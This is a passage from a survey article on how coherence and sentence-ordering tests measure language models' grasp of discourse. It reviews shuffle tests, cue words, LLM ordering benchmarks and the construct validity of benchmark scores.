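| 2 | 94.5 | 91.4 | 98.0 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 96.0 | 87.4 | 95.9 | 59.1 | 80.8 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 53.8 | 77.9 |

A text of 20 sentences, the longest used, has 19 pairs of adjacent sentences. An ordinary shuffle leaves about one of these pairs intact on average, whereas shuffling blocks of five sentences leaves at least 16. Block shuffling therefore usually keeps a pronoun with the noun it refers to and "however" with the statement it contrasts with. It also keeps "first" and "second" in order if they are in the same block. The remaining evidence of shuffling is at the joins between blocks and in the overall order of the text.

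Shuffling text in larger blocks reduces the number of surface cues but doesn't remove them. Four blocks have 24 possible orders, 23 of them wrong, and 18 of the wrong orders start with a block other than the first. A reader who notices that an article starts in the middle can often tell that it was shuffled without following the rest.

GPT-2's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing on Reddit posts, which suggests that it had relied mainly on links between nearby sentences. The experiment can't separate links in meaning from links in wording, because the blocks preserve both. The comparison with people is also narrower than the averages suggest. The researchers and a hired proofreader took the test only on news articles, not on the Reddit posts. On news articles, the gap at block size five is 94.0 to 85.3 per cent.

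### The last sentence of a story

Beyer and colleagues compared two ways of using surprisal on 1,871 five-sentence stories. When they shuffled all five sentences and measured the whole text, a small GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to the shuffled version 86 per cent of the time. They then kept the last sentence in place, shuffled the other four, and measured only the last sentence. Its surprisal was higher after the shuffled context only 50 per cent of the time, the same as chance. For 967 dialogues, the two figures were 96 and 72 per cent.

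So GPT-2 could recognise an ordered story although the order of events made the ending no easier to predict. For some stories, a simpler explanation than a failure to follow the events is that the ending makes sense in either order. In one story, the narrator's friends love going to a club, and the narrator finally goes along, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe. The story ends, "The next weekend, I was asked to please stay home." In the shuffled version, the toe breaks before the friends' love of dancing comes up, but the reader still has all the facts that explain the ending. Beyer and colleagues noticed such cases in their data. Without human results on the same stories, it is hard to say how far above 50 per cent a good reader would score.

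### Topic and order in pretraining

A similar problem affected BERT's original training. Besides predicting missing words, BERT was trained to classify whether one passage followed another. In half of the examples the second passage did follow the first, and in the rest it came from a different document. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued that this task mixes coherence with topic, and that topic is easier to learn. The unrelated sentences that Logeswaran and colleagues added to their ordering task have the same weakness.

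ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was trained on pairs of consecutive passages from one document, either in the right order or swapped, so the topic was the same in both cases. A model trained on BERT's task did no better than guessing on swapped passages, evidently because it had learned to match topics. A model trained on swapped passages could also do BERT's task reasonably well.

Swapping passages removes the topic cue but leaves the order words, and a passage that opens with "Second" or "However" probably didn't come first. Training on order also doesn't guarantee that a model understands connectives. ALBERT models are trained on order, but in Pandia and colleagues' test with Mr Brown's glasses and shoes, all except the largest did worse than guessing.

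### Rating ordinary writing

People rarely want a coherence model to judge shuffled text. In *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, experts rated the coherence of 4,800 emails, forum posts and business reviews as low, medium or high. One model trained to predict these ratings, SentAvg, ignores sentence order. Averaged over the four collections of texts, its accuracy was 54.6 per cent, compared with 55.7 per cent for ParSeq, which uses sentence order, and 48.6 per cent for always choosing the most common rating. On emails from Hillary Clinton's office, SentAvg's scores correlated better with the experts' average ratings than any other model's did.

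Readers may still care about order. The experts saw every text as its author had arranged it, so misplaced sentences may have been a minor reason for low ratings. The researchers read the texts on which all the raters agreed and found that coherent ones used more connectives, such as "however" and "for example", and that incoherent forum posts often had very long sentences. SentAvg can use both cues.

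The small gaps between models also mean little, because the experts often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.18 for reviews to 0.39 for forum posts.

### Translations and summaries

In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020), Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues tested whether models that are good at spotting shuffled text also do well in practical uses. They trained five models on shuffled newspaper articles, then had them choose between a human translation of a news story and a machine translation. They also retrained the models on translations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

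| Model | Shuffle test | Translations | Translations, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6 | 51.8 | 48.7 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Neural entity grid with word vectors | 88.5 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
| LCD, which compares neighbouring sentences | 91.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| UNC | 93.2 | 43.4 | 77.4 |

The three best models on the shuffle test were the three worst on translations, with their order reversed. Mohiuddin and colleagues suggest this is likely because both translations have their sentences in the same order, so a model that has only learned to detect misplaced sentences has no basis for choosing between them.

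However, the translations are an imperfect test of coherence. In a check on 100 samples, people usually preferred the human version, but one machine translation describes protesters who "have taken deadly weapons coup", which a reader would reject in any context. UNC's improvement after retraining may therefore come largely from recognising bad English.

Summaries are a fairer test, and shuffle scores also predicted performance poorly there. On summaries made of sentences copied from news articles, UNC's agreement with human preferences was 0.35, compared with 0.52 for the old entity grid. On summaries in new wording, the figures were 0.68 and 0.71, but from only 60 pairs. The models also did badly at choosing the next line of a conversation from 100 candidates, even after training on conversations. In discussions between students and advisers, the best model picked the right line 6.7 per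 cent of the time.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared shuffling with other kinds of incoherence. They altered human-written passages in several ways and used two measures of how far each altered set differed from ordinary text. One was GPT-2's perplexity, which rises with average surprisal. The other was their own measure, which uses the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, a language model from 2026. Differences are reported in units of the standard deviation of the differences between two sets of unaltered passages.

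| Alteration | GPT-2 perplexity | Measure based on Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction added | 1.1 | 84.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 7.4 | 358 |

GPT-2's perplexity changes with shuffling but not with reversed causes or contradictions. The newer measure detects all three, though its response to shuffling is 14 times as large as its response to reversed causes. This gap is partly because shuffling can affect every sentence in a passage, but it still means a measure can do very well on shuffled text and miss errors in meaning.

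### Harder shuffles and better networks

Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, tried to get more out of shuffled text. They started from XLNet, a pretrained network of the same generation as RoBERTa, and trained it to give each text a score f. For a pair of texts, training reduces the loss

L = max(0, τ − f(original) + f(shuffled)),

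which reaches zero once the original's score leads by the margin τ.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then made the shuffled examples harder. Their program created 50 shuffled copies of an article, scored them with the current model, and trained the model on the five it had rated most coherent. A model that relies on "first" and "second" will give a high score to a copy that happens to keep those words in order, and training on that copy pushes the model to use other evidence. Harder examples could therefore, in principle, reduce reliance on order words, but the researchers didn't test this.

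They did test their models on other tasks. In one, the model had to pick the summary that people had rated more coherent, and in another, it had to choose the right ending of a story. In a third, one version of a text contained a sentence from another document. All the models in the table were trained only on *Wall Street Journal* articles and shuffled copies of them. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

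| Model | Shuffle test | Summaries | Intruders, news | Intruders, Wikipedia | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 94.1 | 46.3 | 67.2 | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| XLNet, only the output layer trained | 71.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 51.7 |
| XLNet, fully trained on pairs | 98.2 | 64.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| XLNet, with more and harder shuffles | 98.6 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 72.0 | 74.6 |

The extra and harder shuffles raised scores on the new tasks by only one to three points, and the gain on story endings was about as large as the variation between training runs. Replacing UNC with a fully trained XLNet raised scores by 15 to 25 points.

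The more interesting comparison is between the two middle rows, which both use XLNet. In one of them, training on shuffled articles updated the whole network, and accuracy on story endings rose from 51.7 to 71.8 per cent. Both possible endings to a story follow the same four sentences in the same order, so the model can't have succeeded by detecting misplaced sentences. It also hadn't been trained on endings written to be wrong, so it couldn't have learned their style. Training on shuffled text seems to have taught it something more general, or at least made its existing knowledge usable. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the small GPT-2 in Beyer and colleagues' study chose the right ending 61 per cent of the time with no such training.

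XLNet models trained only to detect intruders scored about 95 per cent on the shuffle test, although they had never seen shuffled text in training. This makes it less likely that Laban and colleagues' RoBERTa got most of its score by learning peculiarities of shuffled text.

The choice of intruders may explain why they taught a model to recognise disorder when BERT's next-passage task had not. In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modeling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) took each intruder from a document on a similar topic and favoured those that XLNet found hard to detect. They also checked that intruders couldn't easily be detected without context. When XLNet judged each sentence in isolation, it was right on 55.4 per cent of the Wikipedia texts, and always answering "no intruder" would have scored 55.1. Since topic and style were of little use, the model had to learn how sentences connect.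 The comparison with BERT's task isn't exact, though, because a shuffled article has many bad joins and a swapped pair of passages has only one.

These connections can still depend on wording. On small sets of altered texts, Jwalapuram and colleagues' best model detected every wrong pronoun, such as "it" for the mother of twins. It detected 78 per cent of altered conjunctions and the same share of misplaced negations. One alteration it missed was in a sentence about a school that "was founded in 1908, but has been a non-profit organization since 1956". The original has "and", but many readers would accept either word. The connective replacements in newspaper articles had the same problem.

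### Adding relations and entities

More recent work gives the model information about connections directly. In *Discourse Relation-Enhanced Neural Coherence Modeling*, Liu and Strube (2025) used a separate parser to label the relation between each pair of neighbouring sentences, such as cause or contrast, and gave these labels to a coherence model along with the text. With RoBERTa as the text encoder, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 62.3 per cent on the 4,800 rated texts and from 75.1 to 77.5 per cent on essays by learners of English.

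Liu and Strube also trained a simple classifier on the labels alone. On the essays, it was right 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for a similar classifier that used the text. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 50.5 per cent, so the order of the relations matters. On emails from the company Enron, the classifiers scored 44.2 per cent with labels and 46.2 per cent with text. Liu and Strube call these scores comparable, but both are little better than the 44.0 per cent that would come from always choosing the most common rating.

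It isn't clear whether the gain comes from content or from cues. The parser is right for 89.6 per cent of relations that have a connective, where it can mostly rely on that word, and for 67.8 per cent of those without one, where it has to use the content. A "contrast" label may therefore reflect an understanding of two sentences or just the word "however". Liu and Strube could have tested which by supplying only the labels for sentences without connectives. The labels do seem to transfer between collections better than wording does. They raised accuracy from 51.8 to 56.3 per cent when models trained on the Enron emails rated the other three collections.

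In a later paper, *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025), Liu and Strube added links between sentences that mention the same person or thing. Accuracy on the rated texts was 61.8 per cent with these links, 62.5 with discourse relations and 63.2 with both. The links come from pronouns and repeated nouns, which are features of the wording, so this part of the gain is mainly better use of cues. These cues are legitimate, since a reader would also notice that the person had changed if a story about John ended with Maria missing her flight.

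### Training on several conditions of coherence

In *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment*, Maimon and Tsarfaty (2025) started from a linguistic theory that sets three conditions for coherence. The sentences of a coherent text are linked (cohesion), can all be true together (consistency) and bear on the topic (relevance). For example, "My father is dead now. That's why he has decided to smoke a pipe" is linked but inconsistent.

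They trained the language model T5 on five tasks that reflect these conditions:

- restoring the order of shuffled stories
- naming the relation between two sentences without a connective
- finding unstated links between noun phrases, such as a birth and the country it happened in
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it
- finding an irrelevant sentence

After further training on human ratings, the model was right about 76.4 per cent of the real-world texts. Without the five tasks, it was right about 56.3 per cent, and when three unrelated tasks, such as translation, replaced them, it was right about 52.8 per cent.

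This gain is about nine times as large as the one Liu and Strube got from relations, and it is surprising because the texts' raters agreed so little. The control is also weaker than it looks, because each unrelated task had about 15,000 examples, whereas the task of recognising contradictions had 393,000 on its own. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training.

The chosen tasks test the use of content more than shuffling does. To name a relation without a connective, a model must use the sentences themselves, and a contradiction can occur in any order. But such tasks have their own cues. RoBERTa, for example, judged sentence pairs in SNLI from the second sentence alone. Maimon and Tsarfaty even explain the ordering task with sentences about a parser that contain "first", "then" and "finally", so a program could order them without knowing what a parser is.

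Training on all five tasks also raised the share of stories the model restored to their exact order, from 75.7 to 83.8 per cent. The other four tasks contain no shuffled stories, so the improvement can't come from more practice at ordering them. But the irrelevant-sentence task does give the model more examples of how such stories usually run, because it uses stories from the same collection in their original order, with one sentence added. Testing both versions of the model on stories with the order words removed would show whether the extra tasks had made it less dependent on those words.

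## Do large language models order sentences by content?

A large language model can order sentences zero-shot when a user pastes them in and asks for the best order. As in the zero-shot shuffle test, words that signal order stay in the text, and the model has learned from ordinary writing how people use them. Its training data may also have included the test texts, which was hardly a concern with the small networks of 2016.

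### Scores on seven collections

*BeDiscovER* reports zero-shot scores for seven collections, including all four sets of abstracts that the early neural models ordered. Its developers gave each model up to about 900 texts per collection. They put a tag in front of each sentence and asked the model to order the tags to "form a coherent paragraph". The table shows the perfect match ratio in per cent for two models that reason at length before answering. The last column shows the best result from a network fine-tuned for sentence ordering.

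| Collection | GPT-5-mini (high effort) | DeepSeek-R1 | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAN abstracts | 66.3 | 64.8 | 73.9 |
| arXiv abstracts | 55.0 | 46.6 | 62.6 |
| NIPS abstracts | 58.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| NSF grant abstracts | 17.8 | 15.7 | 30.6 |
| Five-sentence stories (ROCStories) | 75.7 | 77.1 | 89.1 |
| Picture stories | 35.0 | 36.4 | 55.6 |
| Film plots from Wikipedia | 23.0 | 23.8 | 25.8 |

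Gong and colleagues' pointer network restored the original sentence order of 40.4 per cent of arXiv abstracts in 2016, after training on hundreds of thousands. GPT-5-mini restored 55.0 per cent without such training, though on a different selection of test abstracts. Fine-tuned systems still score higher on every dataset, by two or three points on the NIPS abstracts and film plots and by about 20 on the picture stories. Agrawal and colleagues found that a caption's position in a story is fairly predictable from that caption alone, and a model can learn such habits of caption writers much more easily from examples.

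Setting GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort to low reduced the share of texts it restored by two to eight percentage points, depending on the collection. Model size made a bigger difference, at least among small models. On the AAN abstracts, Qwen3 scored 21.1 per cent with 1.7 billion parameters and 59.6 per cent with 32 billion. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5-mini was a small version even then. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores do not show what the best models can do now.

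Long texts were the hardest. *BeDiscovER* pooled the collections and grouped the texts by length, and the model ordered no text of more than 17 sentences perfectly. It put only about 15 per cent of the sentences in these texts in the right position. Fine-tuned systems manage roughly 30 to 40 per cent at similar lengths. Random ordering gets one sentence right on average, whatever the length, which is 5.6 per cent of an 18-sentence text.

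Position accuracy is a harsh measure for long texts, though. If a model moves the opening sentence of an 18-sentence text to the end and orders the rest perfectly, every sentence is in the wrong position and the accuracy is 0. But only 17 of the 153 pairs are in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is 0.78. A model with a position accuracy of 15 per cent may therefore still get the overall order fairly right.

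### An abstract and a story

In its main results and error analysis, *BeDiscovER* breaks the scores down by collection and length, but not by whether a text contains order words. Two of the printed examples give some idea of the texts the models had to order.

One AAN abstract is about putting medical events in order. In their original order, its sentences begin "We investigate the problem", "We represent each medical event", "Such a representation allows us", "Interestingly, we observe" and "This finding has important implications". None of the five sentences contains an order word, yet a program could work out the order from these openings alone, because "We investigate" is a common way to start, "such a representation" fits after "we represent", and "this finding" refers to an earlier finding. Removing order words would leave this abstract unchanged, and even if a model recovered the original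 order perfectly, that would be weak evidence that it had understood anything about medical events.

The other example is a story in which Tom lends a friend his phone. The friend keeps using it and draining the battery, Tom gets it back "way later", and the phone dies "shortly after". The fact that use drains a battery gives a model some help with the order, but the phone could just as well have died in the friend's hands, before Tom got it back. A model that chose this order would produce a story that makes sense but miss the perfect match. *BeDiscovER* has no human scores for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the models' errors are orders that readers would accept.

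GPT-5-mini restored more of these five-sentence stories than of any kind of abstract. A model that depended mainly on the stock phrases of research papers should have done worse on the stories, which don't contain them. This is some evidence that the model used other information, possibly content. But the stories have their own cues, such as the main character's name in the first sentence. GPT-5-mini scored 40 points lower on the picture stories, which also have five sentences. We would expect such a gap if the model uses content, because some of the captions are so generic.

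### Have the models seen the texts before?

All seven collections are public, and the companies that make the largest models don't publish lists of their training texts. *BeDiscovER* therefore cautions that a score could reflect either reasoning or memory. It suggests that training on similar texts may have helped GPT-5-mini order the abstracts. It includes new data sets for other tasks to reduce this risk, but its ordering collections date from 2016 to 2021.

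Memory could also explain a high score. A model that had memorised an abstract could restore it without any order words, even if the content left the order open. Verbatim memory can't be the whole explanation, because it should work for long texts too. GPT-5-mini restored only 23 per cent of film plots from Wikipedia, which are among the most widely copied texts online. Vague familiarity is harder to exclude. A model may slightly favour the original order because those sentences appeared in that order in its training data, and this could decide between two plausible orders of a short text. Abstracts written after a model's training ended would be a much cleaner test.

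Large language models can do much worse on arithmetic problems when the setting is unfamiliar. In *DIMSUM*, Sharma, Barman and colleagues (2025) altered the harder problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems, in three ways. Llama 3.1-70B solved 96.0 per cent of the originals and 94.9 per cent with new numbers, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its score to 80.8 per cent. It solved only 59.6 per cent when the researchers changed the setting but kept the steps of the calculation, for example by turning food into digital files and weight into storage size. The new settings may also be harder because they are less natural, but a fall of 36 points still suggests that a model's score on familiar texts can be a poor guide to its score on unfamiliar ones.

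When the researchers added a description of how the sentences in each problem were related, the score in the new settings rose to 89.9 per cent. Under their rules for this description, "first", "second" and "finally" mark position, and the model should move a misplaced sentence to where its marker indicates. This suits a normal text with its sentences out of order, but it would fail on the egg recipe with "First" and "Finally" swapped.

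### Fifty passages from one book

Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, cut old books from Project Gutenberg into consecutive passages, removed the chapter headings and shuffled the passages. Their printed example has 50 passages from Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*. Removing the headings limits the cues available, because "Chapter 1" and "Chapter 2" would have served as order cues and a novel has few stock phrases that do the same.

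The researchers used this task and 21 others to study how difficulty grows with the amount of text. A model has to check each passage once to find a single fact, but it may have to compare every pair of passages to restore their order. The number of passages in a typical test item rose from 12 to 116, and the number of pairs from 66 to 6,670.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 20,000 examples of the task. They graph its tau without giving the values, but they describe the reordering task as so difficult that scores approach zero, the level of random ordering. Even smaller versions of the model sometimes couldn't learn tasks of this kind at all, so larger models may well do better.

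This result doesn't show that the model depended on cue words elsewhere. It may have failed because it didn't follow the plot, or because it couldn't keep track of thousands of comparisons. Running the same test with the chapter headings left in would help separate these explanations. If the score stayed near zero, the number of passages would probably be the main problem.

The passages also contain surface cues. One from *Flatland* begins "Linelander. Only by the sound of the voice", and "Linelander" looks like the end of a sentence that started in the previous passage. A program could join such passages by matching the broken halves, without following the story. A success on this test would therefore need checking too, ideally with passages cut only between sentences.

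### Four characters with one right order

Another difficulty with ordering sentences is that several orders may be acceptable, as with Tom's phone. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using characters instead of sentences. Its test, OrderProbe, consists of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Annotators removed expressions with more than one accepted form. Four characters can be arranged in 24 orders, and the models had to restore the correct one from each of the other 23 and explain the expression's meaning.

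When asked directly, twelve models restored 12 to 31 per cent of the expressions, while people restored 46.5 to 88.6 per cent, depending on the script. The wording of the request made a large difference for some models. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 20.1 to 62.2 per cent when it had to write a line of reasoning before its answer, whereas Qwen-3-8B's fell from 15.8 to 12.6. The low scores are therefore partly due to how the researchers asked and, like GPT-5-mini's scores, don't show the limit of what current models can do.

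Expressions with two parallel halves were the easiest. One example is *qing guo qing cheng*, literally "topple state, topple city", which describes a woman of great beauty. Because "topple" occurs twice, the characters have only 12 distinguishable orders. A model that recognises the pattern "topple X, topple Y" can narrow these to two without knowing what the expression means. The pattern helps much as "In this paper" and "Results show" do in an abstract. Only convention settles which of the two orders is right, because toppling a state and then a city is no more logical than the reverse.

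Kang and colleagues also found that models often explained an expression correctly but failed to restore its order. This suggests that a model can understand a text without being able to order it, but the result is weak evidence about whole sentences. A reader can often infer the order of a story from its events, whereas the order within a fixed expression is mostly a matter of custom. The researchers also tested invented expressions, to check whether the models were just recalling familiar ones, and the scores were slightly lower. It is even less clear why a model should prefer the order the researchers chose for those.

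### What a connective reveals about unknown things

A model that orders sentences by content also has to understand the words that connect them. *WUGNECTIVES* tests this with invented events, such as Wugfest, and with invented things. For example, the model reads "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" and has to answer whether wugs are leafy vegetables. The answer is yes. It is also yes for "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", because the "although" makes sense only if wugs are leafy vegetables. The test has 740 such statements with 41 connectives. Twelve versions of the question make 8,880 items in total, and guessing would get half of them right.

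The 17 models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, did moderately well with causal connectives such as "because" and "so", on which 13 of them scored at least five points above chance. Every model scored near chance with "although" and similar connectives, and some did worse than chance when the sentence began with "although" or "even though". Even the best model overall, a version of Qwen-2.5 with extra training on written-out reasoning, failed on "although".

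Some of the "although" items are open to debate. The researchers discuss the sentence "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York", which might mean that Austin has no tall buildings or just that it has fewer. They tried to avoid this ambiguity by choosing properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being an island. Still, a few doubtful items are unlikely to explain why all the models failed consistently.

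The questions about time are closer to sentence ordering, and their connectives include "then", "next", "later" and "finally". In "Wugfest happened, then Daxday took place", the event mentioned first also happened first. Always choosing the event mentioned first would be right for 92.5 per cent of the items with connectives of this type, and for 56.4 per cent of those with the other type, which includes "after" and "once". Weighted by the number of items, this rule would be right for about 73 per cent overall without using the connective. A model's high score on "then" is therefore very weak evidence that it understands the word. The rule would also be no help with shuffled sentences, because shuffling destroys the order of mention.

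In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores went up, and larger models now did better than smaller ones, which they had not done with the invented words. But a model can know that mangos are fruits without reading the sentence. Similarly, in sentence ordering, a model that knows about cooking can order the egg recipe without understanding "then".

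*BeDiscovER* tested GPT-5-mini on connectives and time, and the results show how easily a test can underestimate a model. One task was to choose which of four labels described the function of "otherwise" in a sentence. GPT-5-mini was right 35.5 per cent of the time when given only the labels, and 71.8 per cent when also given a definition and an example for each. The label "Enumeration", for instance, applies when "otherwise" introduces another option, as in going to the beach or otherwise staying at home with a book. Few people would guess that from the name, so the lower score largely measured how well the model understood the labels.

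In another task, models had to say how two events in a news report were related in time. On one set of reports, GPT-5-mini scored 43.4 out of 100 and the best fine-tuned system scored 70.2, on a measure that combines missed and wrong answers. Most of GPT-5-mini's difficulty was with events that overlapped, happened at the same time or included one another. It could generally tell when one event came before another, which matters much more for ordering sentences by their events.

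### Tracing a connective through GPT-2

In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) looked for the parts of a network responsible for a connective's effect, which right and wrong answers alone can't show. In their task, a model reads "Bob is hungry" followed by a connective, then chooses between two continuations. The right one is "he goes to the canteen" after "so" and "the canteen is closed" after "but". Only the connective differs between the two versions, so any change in the model's preference must come from that word. The full set has 27,754 items, and its connectives include "then" and "previously".

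The model was GPT-2 medium, a small network from 2019 made of many components that pass numbers to one another. The researchers ran the model on the "so" version and recorded these numbers. They then ran it on the "but" version and replaced the numbers on chosen connections with the recorded ones. If the model then leaned towards "he goes to the canteen", those connections carried the effect of the connective.

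Trying every connection separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated each one's effect with a gradient:

effect ≈ (numbers with "so" − numbers with "but") · gradient of the preference.

Unlike the saliency maps of 2016, this estimate accounts for how much the numbers differ between the two versions, but it still relies on a gradient. Miao and Kan therefore used it only to select connections. They then checked the selection by actually replacing the numbers and measuring how much of the full model's preference for the right continuation came back.

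For most relations, about 200 connections, or 0.2 per cent of the total, restored roughly 90 per cent of this preference. The same number of randomly chosen connections restored almost none. A set of connections that helps the model predict "John" after "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" restored about 50 per cent. So part of the effect seems to come from connections used to predict text in general, and the rest from connections more specific to relations between clauses.

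This is strong evidence that the connective changes the model's choice through a small part of the network. It is less clear whether that part represents the meaning of "but". "Closed" is a disappointing word, and a model could choose it after "but" by expecting a change of tone, as GPT-2 could have done in the stories about Liz's exam. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative continuations, while the originals came from collections of real text. A model could also use this difference in style if some connectives appeared mostly with one kind of continuation. One of the researchers checked 40 items and found them all valid, but checking their meaning wouldn't reveal a cue in their style.

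The method would suit sentence ordering. An experimenter could change "First" to "Finally" in one step of a recipe, see whether the model moved that step, and trace which connections were responsible. The experiment would need a more capable model than GPT-2 medium, which needed fine-tuning just to choose between two continuations and still got about one in five wrong.

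## What does a high ordering score say about a language model?

GPT-5-mini restored the exact order of 58.6 per cent of the 377 NIPS abstracts in *BeDiscovER*. This result is too narrow to establish that the model understands how texts in general are organised.

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. A test has construct validity if its scores are evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. Inferring an ability from a sentence-ordering score requires several claims, each of which adds an assumption.

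| Claim | Added assumption | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model restores 60 per cent of these abstracts | – | – |
| It can order research abstracts in general | The abstracts are typical and new to the model | The model saw them in training, or they are unusually easy |
| It orders them by content | Order words and stock phrases aren't enough | A model that sees only those cues scores nearly as well |
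| It can order other texts by content | Other texts pose a similar problem | The score falls sharply on stories or news articles |
| It understands how texts are organised | Ordering is a fair sample of that ability | The model can't say how two passages are related or notice a missing step |

A score can also be too low, because it counts every order but the author's as wrong.

The broadest claim, that a high ordering score shows a general knowledge of discourse, is the hardest to support. *BeDiscovER* describes its scores as only "indirect evidence" of what a model knows about discourse, and reports that even the best models tested had trouble naming the relations between passages. A model can therefore order sentences fairly well but still be poor at a closely related task.

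*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from a 1955 psychology paper. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. The coherence models that Mohiuddin and colleagues trained on shuffled articles failed the first check, because the models that were best at spotting shuffled text were worst at choosing between translations. The second check is probably harder for large language models to pass, because a strong model tends to do well at most tasks. A correlation between ordering and summarising scores, for example, may reflect general ability.

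### How often do researchers check?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers design benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. A keyword search, a language model and 29 expert reviewers narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence that their benchmark measured it. Some of that evidence was thin, such as the suggestion that a design better captured what users want. Only 32.4 per cent compared the models with people, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). They also reflect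 only what researchers reported, so a benchmark may be valid even if its paper gave no evidence for it.

The missing uncertainty estimates matter for sentence ordering. With 377 abstracts and a score of 58.6 per cent, the standard error is

√(0.586 × 0.414 / 377) = 0.025,

so the 95 per cent range is about five percentage points either way. The best fine-tuned system scored 61.2 per cent on the NIPS abstracts. Without a comparison text by text, that difference is too small to show which of the two is better.

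### Answering with part of the question missing

Recent experiments show that current models can do well on a test without the material it asks about. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without the images. On six widely used benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy on average. They often described images they had never received and based their answers on those descriptions.

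This measure includes lucky guesses. If a question has four options, and a model is right 50 per cent of the time with the image and 25 per cent without it, the model keeps half its accuracy by guessing alone. But guessing can't explain another result from Asadi and colleagues, who trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, again without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The wording of the questions evidently contained many clues to the answers.

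A model's score also depends on how researchers withhold information. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they just left the image out. A cue-only baseline for sentence ordering could be too low for the same reason if researchers asked a model to guess the order from a few visible words.

In a similar experiment with text, *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks. In one condition, the models saw only the four answer choices and had to reconstruct the question. The strongest models recovered about 25 per cent of the questions. They may have seen some of these questions in training, but the choices can also reveal the subject, since four antibiotics suggest a question about an infection. When the models saw the question without the choices, the gap between smaller and larger models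 widened from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the multiple-choice format had made the smaller models look better than they were.

A model may also use the choices together with the question, for example by ruling out options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to answer without options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models also beat chance when shown only the options, but much longer reasoning hardly improved those scores, so extra reasoning seems to help mainly when the model also sees the question.

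A model that answers correctly from partial information isn't always using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, considers how models reach an answer without seeing the question. Models were much more accurate on items they could answer from the choices alone, but slightly less accurate on items the toolkit flagged as having a shortcut. Removing every item a model can solve without the question would therefore remove many that are merely easy.

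### What a cue-aided score is still good for

A high ordering score can still predict how useful a model will be, even if the score depends heavily on cue words. Suppose a model has to restore the order of a report whose paragraphs were jumbled during scanning. Real reports contain "first", "second" and "in conclusion", so a model that uses such words to order abstracts well will probably do well here too.

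This defence depends on the cues meaning the same thing in both places. When a program assembles a summary from several documents, a sentence with "second" may appear without its matching "first", or with a "first" from another document. The program could then put two unrelated sentences in sequence because they look like parts of one list.

A test can also contain a cue that a model doesn't use. On COPA, for example, Kavumba and colleagues found that RoBERTa relied little on the cues within the answer choices.

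A model that uses a cue may still be able to do without it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) compared coherent stories with versions in which an event no longer fitted, such as a vegetarian eating a cheeseburger. All the language models tested assigned the event a lower probability in the incoherent version, so they were sensitive to at least some incoherence in content, whether or not they also rely on cue words such as "first" and "second".

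Predictions based on cues become much less reliable once people have a reason to produce the cues. This is a particular risk when a program grades essays.

### Grading essays

Essay graders legitimately look for transition words. The scoring guide in *ICLE++* (2026) has one scale for coherence, which rewards sensible transitions, and another for cohesion. An essay gets the top cohesion score of 4 for "appropriate transition words", a 2 for few of them and a 1 for almost none. A program that counted these words would follow part of the guide quite well, but it would be wrong to treat the count as evidence that the ideas were connected.

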